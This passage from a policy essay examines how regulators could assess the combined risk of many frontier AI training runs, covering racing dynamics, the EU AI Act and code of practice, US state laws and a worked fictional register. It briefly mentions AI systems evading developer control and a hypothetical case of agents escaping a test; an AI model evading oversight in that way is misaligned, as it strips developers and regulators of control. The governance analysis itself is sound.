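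A run's contribution can therefore be negative in principle, if the run lowers rivals' risk by more than its own risk plus any risk it adds by making rivals hurry. Suppose developer A's run carries a risk of 0.2 per cent and teaches A a safety technique that four rivals adopt. If each rival's risk falls from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent, the run's contribution is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 percentage points. But if the run also makes two of those rivals hurry, raising each one's risk by 0.3 points, the contribution is 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.6 = +0.4 points.

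Amodei accepts that his strategy involves a tension, because it works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic's record supports the strategy and says the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's lead induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks this is a bad trade, since he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can set a good example from second place. If so, an assessor shouldn't credit a frontier run with all the benefits of that example, because the company could have set much of it without the run.

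Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, objects to the example itself. In a debate described by Albergotti (2025) in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, he said that Anthropic's building AI "makes that okay for anybody to build AI". A company known for caution may make building AI look more acceptable than a reckless company would. This effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it or the benefit of Amodei's recruiting stories.

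An assessor could treat both claims alike by giving credit only for specific changes. She can check a claim like "Rival B adopted this security measure in March, after A published it", but not one like "Our presence improves the industry". If she let developers claim unmeasured benefits, every run by a company with a good reputation would be assessed as making a negative contribution to racing, and she could approve any number of them.

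### What could an assessor observe?

Some of what drives a race is visible before a run begins:

| Indicator | How an assessor could observe it | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of close rivals and the gap between them | Scores on common tests, and confidential results from developers | Companies may hold back their best models |
| Conditions that rivals have set for weakening safeguards | Published safety policies | Companies can revise them at short notice |
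| Time set aside for testing | Developers' schedules, checked by evaluators inside the company | A regulator may have no access to foreign developers |
| How and when the developer will announce the run | The developer's own plan | News may leak earlier |
| Rivals' past reactions | Testing times before and after earlier launches | There are few launches, and other causes overlap |

Assessors with inside access can learn things about a developer's pace that outsiders can't work out from launch dates. Anthropic invited researchers from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, to review internal data and interview staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. An assessor therefore shouldn't attribute every acceleration to racing, because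 a developer without rivals would also go faster with better tools.

The same difficulty affects testing times. If B cuts its testing from 12 weeks to six after A announces a run, the assessor can document the cut but not the reason for it. B might have automated its tests. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had built a growing set of automated evaluations because it was improving its models more frequently. To attribute B's extra risk to A, the assessor needs to know what B would have done without A's run, which depends partly on B's motives.

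Outsiders often disagree about motives even when they agree on the facts. Anthropic disclosed its latest training delay to investors in October as a risk to its competitive position, and Amodei presented it in November as a safety measure. Tech Trenches regards this as the same fact spun for two audiences. Both descriptions could be sincere, since a delay can improve safety and also make a company lose its lead. Enmity, which has a large influence in the 2013 model, also can't be inferred from schedules or test scores.

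An assessor can avoid some of this guesswork by reporting a range. For A's run, she might report 0.2 points if nobody reacts, 0.5 if B does and 1.4 if all four rivals do, with the evidence for each case. A published clause that matches the situation would justify giving more weight to a reaction, but a rival's angry remarks in an interview would not.

### Who is responsible for a rival's reaction?

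B chose to cut its testing, so B would ordinarily be held responsible. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* says that pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of the 737 Max, which ultimately cost lives. Few people would blame Airbus for making a popular aircraft. Amodei would similarly apportion liability for AI according to fault, so A would not pay for a disaster caused by B's poor testing unless A had also done something wrong.

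An impact assessment predicts effects and doesn't have to assign blame, so it can still count B's reaction. The judges in *Finch* counted emissions that other people would cause, but only because the oil would inevitably be burned. B's reaction is far from inevitable, so it is more like their example of steel.

Including the reaction also leads to double counting. A's study reports 0.5 points and B's reports 0.8, a total of 1.3, but the two runs together carry a risk of only about 1 per cent. Both studies count the 0.3 points that B added in response to A. A regulator adding up the studies would have to list such reactions separately and leave them out of the sum.

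The regulator may also be better placed than A to prevent the reaction. If it has authority over both companies, it can require B to keep its 12 weeks of testing, and A's contribution falls back to 0.2 points. If it lets B cut the testing, it is partly responsible. If B is in another country, the regulator can't impose this requirement, and the two governments would have to co-operate. The ICJ's view that notification is particularly warranted when an activity significantly affects collective efforts would then be a useful precedent. A government that told its neighbours in advance about a large run and its safeguards might reduce the uncertainty that makes rivals hurry.

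## Do current AI laws and company policies look beyond the single model?

A regulator could add up the risks of several training runs only if developers had to report each run's risk in figures that can be added. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the new American state laws require this. But they do require developers to assess very serious harms, and a few of their provisions come close to counting one developer's model together with others.

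### What "systemic" means in the AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk". *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's list of terms, defines this as a risk specific to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU's market and be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the models. "Systemic" therefore describes how far the harm could reach, and one model from one developer can pose such a risk. This is narrower than the danger from AI as a whole, which readers might expect the phrase to mean because in banking it refers to a danger to the whole financial system.

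The Act also uses the word "cumulative", but in a different sense. The threshold of 10^25 operations in *Article 51* applies to the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model, added up across the stages of that one model's training. Two developers who each use 9 × 10^24 operations both stay below the threshold, however similar their models are.

The main duty, in the text that activeMind.legal's *Article 55* reproduces, is to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level" that may stem from the development, marketing or use of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". This probably makes each company responsible only for the models it supplies, because the duty does not entitle a company to see a rival's test results, and without them it could hardly estimate a combined risk. But the plural "models" could also mean that the risks stem from these models collectively,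 in which case a company that studies only its own has assessed only part of them. The examples of systemic risk in the Act's preamble, available at artificialintelligenceact.eu, also include models that train other models and a single event that sets off a chain reaction.

The comparison with the most advanced models also shifts as AI improves, so an ability that puts a model at the frontier in 2026 may be ordinary by 2028. The model's developer could then argue that the risk is no longer systemic, even if thousands of people still use the model.

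### The European code of practice

Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to comply with these duties, as CSET's *How to Comply with the AI Act* (2025) explains. The European Commission released the code in July 2025. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces its text and a statement by the experts, including Zacherl, who led the drafting of the safety chapter.

Developers who sign the safety chapter always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Nearly every commitment concerns risks "stemming from the model". The developer estimates the probability and severity of each risk, compares the estimate with criteria it has chosen and justified itself, and may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. It must also decide whether "the overall systemic risk" is acceptable,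 which in context seems to mean the combined risks of one model, such as hacking and manipulation. This judgement is therefore cumulative across kinds of harm but probably not across developers.

Some provisions do cover more than a single model. The methods for gathering background information include market analyses of other companies' models and forecasts of trends in computing power. A developer must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest level of danger its models have reached so far, and it may use forecasts made with other developers.

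A developer must also update its assessment if a serious incident or near miss, including one involving another developer's similar model, gives it reason to think its earlier conclusion no longer holds. This is useful when training runs share a flaw. If developer A's agents escape from a test because of a training method that developer B also uses, B would have to reconsider its own model, even though B has had no accident.

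Measure 7.5 comes closest to assessing a run's contribution. The developer's report must give the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, the information to understand whether the model causes "material changes in the systemic risk landscape". Examples include new ways of improving capabilities, more efficient model designs, and techniques that make it easier to train across many sites. If a developer finds a method that halves the computing power needed for a given ability, rivals who learn the method can reach that ability sooner, even if the developer's own model is well guarded. The developer would have to describe the method to the AI Office. Even a developer allowed to submit its full report up to 15 business days late must provide this information without delay.

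Measure 7.5 requires the developer to describe part of the spread of capabilities, but not to estimate how many months sooner its rivals will succeed. It also does not make a change in the landscape a reason to stop.

The AI Office will hold reports from many developers, so it is the obvious body to add up their risk estimates. This will be difficult because the code lets each developer choose how to express its estimates. The Office could not total three estimates if, for example, one developer rated its cyber risk "moderate", another described an attack as unlikely but high-impact, and a third put the probability between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent.

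The office may also lack the staff for this. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting wrote that nobody at the office was responsible for scanning frontier developments and considering what they meant for its work, and they recommended a foresight unit to do so. They expected the safety chapter to apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

### "A single incident" in American state law

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took a different approach, with numbers in the definition. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from a database of AI laws. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use, will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a "single incident" in which a frontier model does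 one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The words "materially contribute" help address cumulative harm because a model need not be the only cause. Suppose a criminal uses one company's model to find a flaw in a power grid's software and another's to write the attack. If the blackout costs $1.2 billion, both developers may have contributed materially, and neither can use the other's role as an excuse. The law supports this reading because it excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software only if the model did not materially contribute.

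The phrase "single incident" has the opposite effect. If criminals use a model for 2,000 separate frauds that cost $1 million each, the total damage is $2 billion, but no single fraud comes near the limit. The law would also leave out most of the slow build-up of smaller harms that Kasirzadeh describes.

Even for one incident, the contribution must be material, and the law sets no percentage. If ten models each supplied a tenth of what an attacker needed, each developer could call its own part immaterial, as each workshop owner on the lake could. The ICJ's reasoning about conduct that is insignificant in isolation was meant to address this argument, and California has no equivalent.

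California's legislators acknowledged the wider problem in the law's opening findings. They wrote that "collective safety" would depend in part on developers taking due care, and that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might become dangerous later. But these findings explain the law's purpose and create no duty to assess anything.

New York and Illinois have largely followed California. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those in the other two states. Illinois's governor signed the state's law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does New York's amended RAISE Act.

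Illinois adds an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028 at the earliest. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor examines whether the developer complies with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate for compliance. An auditor who worked for three developers could therefore find that all three had followed the law without assessing their combined risk.

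California's law requires aggregation only after incidents have happened. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report that combines anonymised information on critical safety incidents. The office will also receive confidential summaries, by default every three months, of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. It could compare these summaries, but the law does not require it to.

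### Before training or before release?

An environmental impact assessment must come before the project, but most AI assessment is due by the model's release. Recital 114 of the EU AI Act calls for evaluations "in particular prior to" a model's first release on the market, followed by continuous assessment. Developers in California must publish a report before or when they make a new frontier model available to others.

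By then the training run is over, which is too late to prevent theft or stop rivals from reacting. Agents may also have already caused harm during testing, as they did at Hugging Face. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a company that kept a powerful model for its own researchers might argue that it had no duties under the Act, although Article 55 lists development among the sources of risk.

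The code of practice partly fills this gap. Developers run quick tests at chosen points during development and should not continue if the risks are unacceptable. They may define these points by the computing power used so far. But the full assessment is only due before release. California's law applies to anyone who has started training a frontier model, but developers must publish a report on the model only when they deploy it.

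Companies also tie most of their own documents to model releases. A developer publishes a system card with a new model to report how it tested the model and what it found. California accepts a system card in place of a separate report if it contains the required information. Anthropic's policy also provides for risk reports on its work. Both cover the company's own models, which is understandable because a company knows little about its rivals' tests.

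A safety case would suit the start of a run better. This is a structured, evidence-based argument that a particular activity is safe enough to go ahead, and nuclear operators have long had to write them. The code of practice already requires something similar before release. The developer must justify why the model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. One such condition could be a rival publishing the weights of an equally capable model. The developer would then have to revise its report, so its conclusion would no longer depend on its own model alone.

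A safety case made before training would have weaker evidence because there is no model to test, so the developer would have to rely on forecasts from earlier and smaller models. The developer could still provide good evidence about its security, the contents of its training data and its criteria for stopping. OpenAI's training delay in September 2026 suggests that such questions need answers before a run begins.

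### When a rival's model lowers the standard

Some rules and policies take other developers' models into account, but mainly as a reason to require less. The code of practice excuses a developer from the code's security commitment if its model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense for a single model, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. Similarly, Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies let them relax their own requirements because of a rival's conduct.

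The code also gives lighter treatment to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. For example, the developer need not hire outside evaluators. To prevent the gradual drift that weakens the marginal-risk test, the code requires that the reference model either went through the full assessment itself or was on the market before the code appeared. A developer therefore can't compare each new model only with the last one that received lighter treatment.

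But the code does not limit how many models can use the same reference. Suppose the reference model carries a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster and ten others, from one developer or several, match it exactly. Each of the ten can have the lighter treatment, but if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the 11 models causes a disaster is about 1.1 per cent.

California's definition is stricter on one point. It excludes the risk from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in similar form only if the source is something "other than a foundation model", the law's term for a general-purpose AI model. A developer can cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that its model's answer adds nothing. Because the exclusion uses a baseline without AI, that baseline does not rise each time somebody releases a new model.

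### Who can see more than one developer?

Someone who works with several developers could notice problems that no single company can see. The outside evaluators whom Amodei wants embedded in companies might be able to do this. If one organisation had evaluators inside two companies, it might discover that both used a training method with the same flaw, or that one cut its testing after the other announced a training run.

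Confidentiality would limit what an outside evaluator working at several companies could do with its findings. Under the code of practice, evaluators who need a developer's secret information must first agree to protect it, so they could not freely warn one company about what they had found at another. Unless their contracts let them report to a regulator, evaluators embedded at two companies would produce two separate studies.

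Government institutes are better placed to compare companies' models. AISI, for example, has tested several companies' models on the same hacking tasks. These tests show which company is ahead, and perhaps how soon a dangerous ability will spread, but they don't estimate total risk. AISI also can't stop a training run because it has no regulations to enforce, as Zacherl and others who drafted the code pointed out.

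Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. Its commitments, which the Associated Press and others reported, are to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, each of which covers a single company. Even good auditors could not assess the industry as a whole unless they shared their findings.

The United States and China also agreed that month on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, according to Axios. Between them, the two governments have authority over most frontier developers, so this is the one arrangement that could in principle cover nearly the whole total. But the channel would mainly help after something has gone wrong, and the dialogue does not oblige either side to assess anything. The limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November would not fill this gap if they applied to each system separately.

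| Instrument | What is assessed | When | By whom | Does it count runs together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic risks from a company's models | Mainly before release, then continuously | The developer | Not expressly |
| EU code of practice | Risks of the model, and its effect on the "systemic risk landscape" | Quick tests during development, full assessment before release | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | In part |
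| California's SB 53 | Risk of a catastrophic "single incident" | Before or at release, and about every three months for internal use | The developer | No, but one incident can have several contributors |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same risk as in California | Law applies from 1 January 2027 | The developer | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Nearly the same risk, and compliance with the law | Before or at release, with yearly audits from 2028 | The developer and an independent auditor | No |
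| System cards and risk reports | The company's own models | Mostly around release | The developer | No |
| Embedded evaluators | One company's work, from the inside | During development | Outside experts | Only if they may compare companies |
| Government testing institutes | Models from several developers | When they have access to the models | Government experts | They compare models but do not total the risks |
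| White House accord | Each company's internal controls | Voluntary, from September 2026 | The company and an outside auditor | No |
| US–China dialogue | Incidents and wider concerns | After incidents and at meetings | The two governments | It could, but need not |

### The case for judging each developer alone

Lawmakers have good reasons to focus on one developer and its model. Responsibility is clear, because the company that trains a model can change its data, safeguards and release date, but not a rival's. If a regulator refused a run because 19 others were already under way, the twentieth developer would bear the consequences of decisions it did not make. A judge could also find it hard to say who had broken the law if the total became too high while every developer stayed within its own limit.

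Developers also will not willingly share their training methods and test results with each other, and regulators should not want them to, because a detailed account of a dangerous ability could help others reproduce it. California lets companies redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and exempts the confidential reports from its public records law. Competing companies that agreed on how many runs to carry out might also break competition law.

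The remaining argument is legal certainty, because a company needs to know its obligations before it spends heavily on a training run. When California's technology department reviews the law's definitions each year, it must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A threshold of 10^26 operations meets both criteria fairly well, but one based on a model's contribution to aggregate risk would fail them if it depended on other companies' secret plans.

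These arguments are strong against making each developer assess the whole industry, but much weaker against having a public body add up the estimates that developers report for their own runs. The EU's AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services already receive confidential information from several companies, none of which has to see another's. The two offices lack a common format for the estimates and an instruction to combine them.

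Cumulative assessment can also give companies some certainty if the regulator announces its method before anyone applies. A British company knows the national carbon budget years ahead, even though other companies' emissions count towards the same limit. An AI developer could similarly know which figures it must report and which total the regulator will compare them with. Approval would still depend partly on what other developers did. That uncertainty is a real disadvantage for the company, but under the present rules the public bears the risk, since nobody is required to check whether 20 separately acceptable runs are acceptable together.

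## What would a cumulative assessment of training runs look like?

For greenhouse gases, the ICJ described a general procedure covering many activities, and individual studies of the particularly significant ones. A regulator could take the same approach to AI training. It would periodically assess all the frontier training planned in a state, or in a group of states that act together, and individually assess the few runs that might take up a large part of the acceptable risk.

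The ICJ opinion provides only this outline. The ceiling, the register of plans, the triggers and the scoring of a run described below are an attempt to fill it in, partly by drawing on existing proposals. All figures in the examples are fictional.

IISD (2026) argues that states can decide what an individual study contains, but that under the ICJ's opinion they must cover downstream effects where relevant. The main downstream effects of a training run are the spread of the model's abilities and the reactions of rivals. A study that stopped on the last day of training would leave out most of these effects.

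### Proposals that already exist

Several authors have suggested licensing large runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a system in which a government knows about and assesses every run above 10^26 operations, and authorises only developers who submit to oversight. The threshold would rise over time to affect only a few systems. Only a few companies could carry out such runs, each once or twice a year. If five companies did two each, a regulator would write ten studies, far fewer than the 10,000 for the workshops on the lake.

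Other proposals would cap computing power by treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor runs from 10^22. Staff of a new international body could inspect the data used in monitored runs, within limits, and their findings would help the body adjust the thresholds. *The Closing Window* (2026) builds on this draft, aiming to keep governments able to restrict AI development if they come to believe that the risks are unacceptable. Governments would track chip production so that only monitored data centres received new chips, and would restrict research that let developers do more with less computing power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) reviews similar controls as parts of a "Compute Pause Button".

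A third group of proposals concerns pace. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asked for stricter federal rules. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted mandatory testing for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. His November outline for legislation went further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists its main elements:

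- a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally;
- independent testing, with government authority to block unsafe models;
- evaluators embedded in the companies;
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to build its successor;
- safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance further.

The first element would require an assessment before the project begins, as the ICJ did in *Pulp Mills*. But requiring a study, a cap and a waiting period for each run would not limit the number of runs, and so would not limit the total risk.

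### Level one: all the planned runs

Twice a year, each developer would send the regulator a confidential plan for every run above 10^25 operations that it expected to start in the next 12 months. The plan would state the start date, computing power, training method, expected abilities, site security, and who would receive the model and when. The regulator would have to estimate foreign developers' progress from published tests and whatever other governments told it.

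It would then add up the risk and compare the sum with a ceiling set by legislators. Suppose the ceiling is a 1 per cent chance a year that AI developed in the state leads to an attack or accident that kills 1,000 people. The register for 2028 might look like this:

| Entry | Risk in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Models trained earlier and still in use | 0.30 |
| A flaw that all developers' shared training method may contain, counted once | 0.20 |
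| Eight planned runs at 0.02 each | 0.16 |
| Reserve for plans that change | 0.08 |
| Total so far | 0.74 |
| Room left under the ceiling | 0.26 |

Adding the chances together is accurate enough because they are small. The first entry matters because a ceiling on new runs alone would ignore models already in use. No individual study could supply the second entry.

If developers applied for the remaining room one after another, the result would again depend on who applied first. The regulator should therefore decide on all the runs in a round together. If two developers each asked for 0.20 points, it could ask both to cut their risk to 0.13, or approve only the run with more expected benefit for its risk. The other developer would then have to return with a safer plan six months later, even though it had done nothing wrong.

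### Trade secrets and national security

Developers would object that the register lists their most valuable plans in one place, where a spy or a careless official could reveal them. The regulator can limit the damage from a leak by storing only what it needs to calculate the sum. Evaluators can examine the training data, code and security on the company's premises, and report a risk estimate without the details behind it. Amodei cites the precedent of bank regulators, who sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees.

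Even a published total can reveal a developer's confidential share of the risk. If only two developers had runs on the register and the regulator published their combined risk as 0.30 points, each could subtract its own share and learn the other's. The regulator could instead announce that between 0.2 and 0.3 points of room remained, but developers would then plan with less certainty than British companies have about the carbon budget.

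The objection partly succeeds on national security. A government would probably keep its military and intelligence models off the register, so the total would be too low by an amount the public could not know. Legislators could lower the civilian ceiling to allow for this, but they would have to guess by how much.

### Competition law

An agreement between competitors to slow down looks much like an agreement to restrict output, which competition law normally forbids. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that American antitrust law might prevent the verified, co-ordinated pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies'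 public statements, including Amodei's remark that co-ordinating on pace would need a waiver and Sam Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and explain how companies could hold safety talks in the meantime. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law does not prohibit legitimate co-operation on safety.

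The existing guidance doesn't settle the matter. Under a 2014 policy statement, companies can usually share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq notes that the statement does not necessarily cover co-ordination on the pace of development, capabilities or release dates, which the plans on the register would contain. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still asked its contributors whether such co-ordination needed special protection.

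The two-level scheme avoids most of this difficulty because developers would report to the regulator, not to each other, and companies that obey the same legal limit have not made an agreement. The White House accord may be riskier in this respect, since its signatories promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests this promise might work as the waiver Amodei wanted, but companies that discussed start dates at those meetings would be relying on an accord that does not expressly grant one.

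Ferguson's worry about moats still applies to the ceiling. Established companies' older models already use 0.30 points in the example, and a newcomer can use only what is left. The regulator could reserve part of the ceiling for newcomers, or require the owners of older models to make them safer or withdraw them when new runs need the room.

### Level two: which runs need their own study?

The ICJ left "particularly significant" undefined, so a law on AI would need a trigger. Computing power is the usual choice, but its advocates disagree about the number. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Four of them specify thresholds for training:

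| Proposal, by first author | Licensing or monitoring from | Prohibited from |
|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah | None listed | 10^25 operations |
| Scher | 10^22 | 10^24 |
| Miotti | 10^25 | 10^27 |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 |

The lowest and highest proposed thresholds for a ban differ by a factor of a thousand, partly because some proposals would stop frontier development and others would allow it to continue under supervision. The threshold for a study can be lower than the threshold for a ban, because an unnecessary study would take the developer weeks of paperwork but wouldn't end the project.

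A regulator could also use the advance that the developer expects over the best existing model, or a plan to publish the weights. Each of these triggers would catch different runs:

| Fictional run | More than 10^26 operations | Expected to advance the frontier | Planned release of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A huge closed model that only matches existing ones | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| A closed model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations and a better method, which beats every rival | Missed | Caught | Missed |
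| An open model that trails the best closed ones but is far ahead of other open ones | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| A short run that teaches an existing closed model to hack | Missed | Caught, if the developer foresees it | Missed |
| A very large and powerful model for the company's own researchers | Caught | Caught, if the forecast is honest | Missed |
| A small open model for translating Welsh | Missed | Missed | Caught, needlessly |

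Computing power is the easiest to check before a run, because the developer must reserve the chips and the electricity. The expected advance is closest to what the regulator cares about, but it is the hardest to establish. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit training by the abilities of the finished system, but wrote in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can confidently predict these before training. A developer also has a reason to forecast a small advance. The regulator could compare each forecast with the finished model's test results and use the difference to correct the developer's next forecast. If the developer's last two models had each solved 50% more tasks than it predicted, the regulator would raise its next forecast by 50%.

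The regulator could require a study if any trigger applied, with an exception for weights that would not outperform the best existing open model. If the forecasts were accurate, this rule would exempt the Welsh translator and cover the other five runs. A developer who decided only after training to publish the weights would need a study before publishing them.

This assessment would still miss some dangerous work. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a run of 10^22 operations takes about a week on 16 advanced chips, so a small group could further train an open model without coming near any of these triggers. *The Closing Window* acknowledges that a regime able to stop such work would have to consolidate and monitor even small clusters of chips. A regulator aiming for ten studies a year would have to leave small clusters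 to the police and cybersecurity teams.

### A run from plan to decision

Larkspur, a fictional company, plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations. Training would run from January to April 2028, and the company would publish the weights on 1 May. It expects the model to be much better at hacking than any open model. Both the computing power and the planned release trigger an individual study.

The assessor starts with the baseline. A foreign company has announced that it will publish the weights of a comparable model on 1 September, so Larkspur's run would make the ability openly available four months earlier. Without Larkspur, the register stands at 0.74 points, with 0.26 left.

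She then estimates the three contributions:

- **The run's own risk.** Evaluators inside Larkspur test its security and try out smaller models trained by the same method. They estimate a risk of 0.08 points from theft, accidents during testing and misuse of the company's own service. They leave out the flaw that the shared training method may contain, because the register already counts it.
- **Diffusion.** A panel of experts thinks that an open model with this hacking ability would create a 0.6 per cent chance a year of the disaster, after allowing for the help it gives defenders. Four months of earlier access add 0.6 × 4 ÷ 12 = 0.20 points.
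- **Racing.** The regulator can hold domestic rivals to their testing schedules, so the assessor expects no added risk from them. A foreign rival's published policy lets it weaken its safeguards if another company releases a comparable model without any. She thinks there is an even chance that it would do so, which would raise its risk by 0.12 points, and counts half of this, 0.06. The foreign rival is not on the register, so nobody counts the reaction twice.

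The three add up to 0.34 points, which is 0.08 more than the room left. In a traditional impact assessment, the assessor must also consider alternatives to the project, and this is where the study becomes most useful:

| Option | Own risk | Diffusion | Racing | Total | Fits within 0.26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkspur's plan | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.34 | No |
| Start two months later and improve security first | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.22 | Yes |
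| Staged access, with the weights on 1 August | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Original plan, with safety results shared with other developers | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.34 | No |

Under staged access, chosen security teams would get the model in May and paying customers in June, through Larkspur's own servers. Defenders would have three months to repair flaws before anyone could download the weights. Rivals could use the June release to distil a copy, so the regulator would also require limits on bulk use.

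Sharing safety results counts for nothing in the table because no other developer has yet changed its plan in response. But if Larkspur's tests revealed a flaw in the common training method, the developers of the eight other runs could avoid it, and the 0.20 points on the register might fall. Refusing the run would add no risk, but hospitals and researchers who wanted an open model would have to wait for the foreign one.

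The regulator approves staged access, which leaves 0.07 points for others. It sets security conditions and requires tests one-third and two-thirds of the way through training. Larkspur must also share its safety results with the other developers, because this takes little effort and may help.

### How much of this is measurement?

The assessor can measure or verify the computing power, the training schedule, the results of smaller models and the text of the rival's policy. The probabilities of 0.08 and 0.6 per cent are expert judgements informed by tests, and the even chance of a reaction is little more than an educated guess. The 1 per cent ceiling and the choice of 1,000 deaths are political decisions that testing cannot settle.

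These judgements can change the result. Suppose some experts put the yearly chance of the disaster from an open model at 0.2 per cent and others at 1.8 per cent. Larkspur's original plan would then add from 0.21 to 0.74 points, and staged access from 0.16 to 0.29. Both plans fit within the room left at the low estimate, and neither does at the high one. Staged access is still safer than the original plan at every estimate, because it cuts early access from four months to one.

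The assessment is therefore better at choosing between versions of a run than at deciding whether the run should happen. Refusing a run should require stronger evidence, for example that on most of the experts' estimates even its safest version would exceed the room left.

The total also depends on the date of the foreign release. If that release slipped from September to January, staged access would bring the ability forward by five months instead of one, and the total would rise to 0.39 points. The regulator could avoid this by allowing Larkspur to publish the weights no more than a month before a comparable open model was due.

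### Plans that change during training

An assessment made once, before a training run starts, would soon be out of date. A coal company knows roughly how much coal it will dig up, but an AI developer may find halfway through a run that its model has an ability nobody forecast, or may double the computing power because early results are good.

The tests at a third and two-thirds of the run are meant to show whether the model is riskier than forecast. Suppose Larkspur's model turns out to be better at hacking than the company expected, and the evaluators raise its own risk from 0.08 to 0.18 points. Under staged access the total becomes 0.29, which is 0.03 more than the regulator had room for. The regulator can take the difference from the reserve of 0.08. If the reserve were empty, Larkspur would have to pause until it had improved its safeguards or found other ways to reduce the risk.

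Developers would have to file a new plan if they changed the training method, brought the release forward, or used, say, a quarter more computing power than they had announced. Further training after the main run would count towards the total used. The draft by Scher and colleagues deals with a similar problem by banning further training of existing models above 10^23 operations.

It is harder to refuse to let a run continue when a surprise comes late. By two-thirds of the way through, Larkspur has spent most of its money and will argue that stopping would waste it, as the owners of an almost finished oil field would. The first test therefore matters more, though it reveals less because the model is still weak.

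### Who would do the assessing?

Few people can judge the safety of a frontier model, and the companies employ many of them. Six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic's new models on terms similar to employees' since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. If each of five developers needed a team of that size, the regulator would have to find 30 such people, plus staff to compare and add up their findings. A rich country could do this, but not quickly, and a shortage of evaluators would limit approvals.

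Smaller countries could rely on an assessment by a larger one. In the text of its opinion circulated by the United Nations, the ICJ accepts that a state may not be at fault if it lacks the resources to obtain and act on scientific information. A country that hosts frontier developers could hardly claim to lack those resources.

Six good researchers inside a company can tell whether it follows its own security rules, but they cannot reliably predict what a model will do before it is trained. The checkpoints partly remedy this.

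### Delay for those who comply

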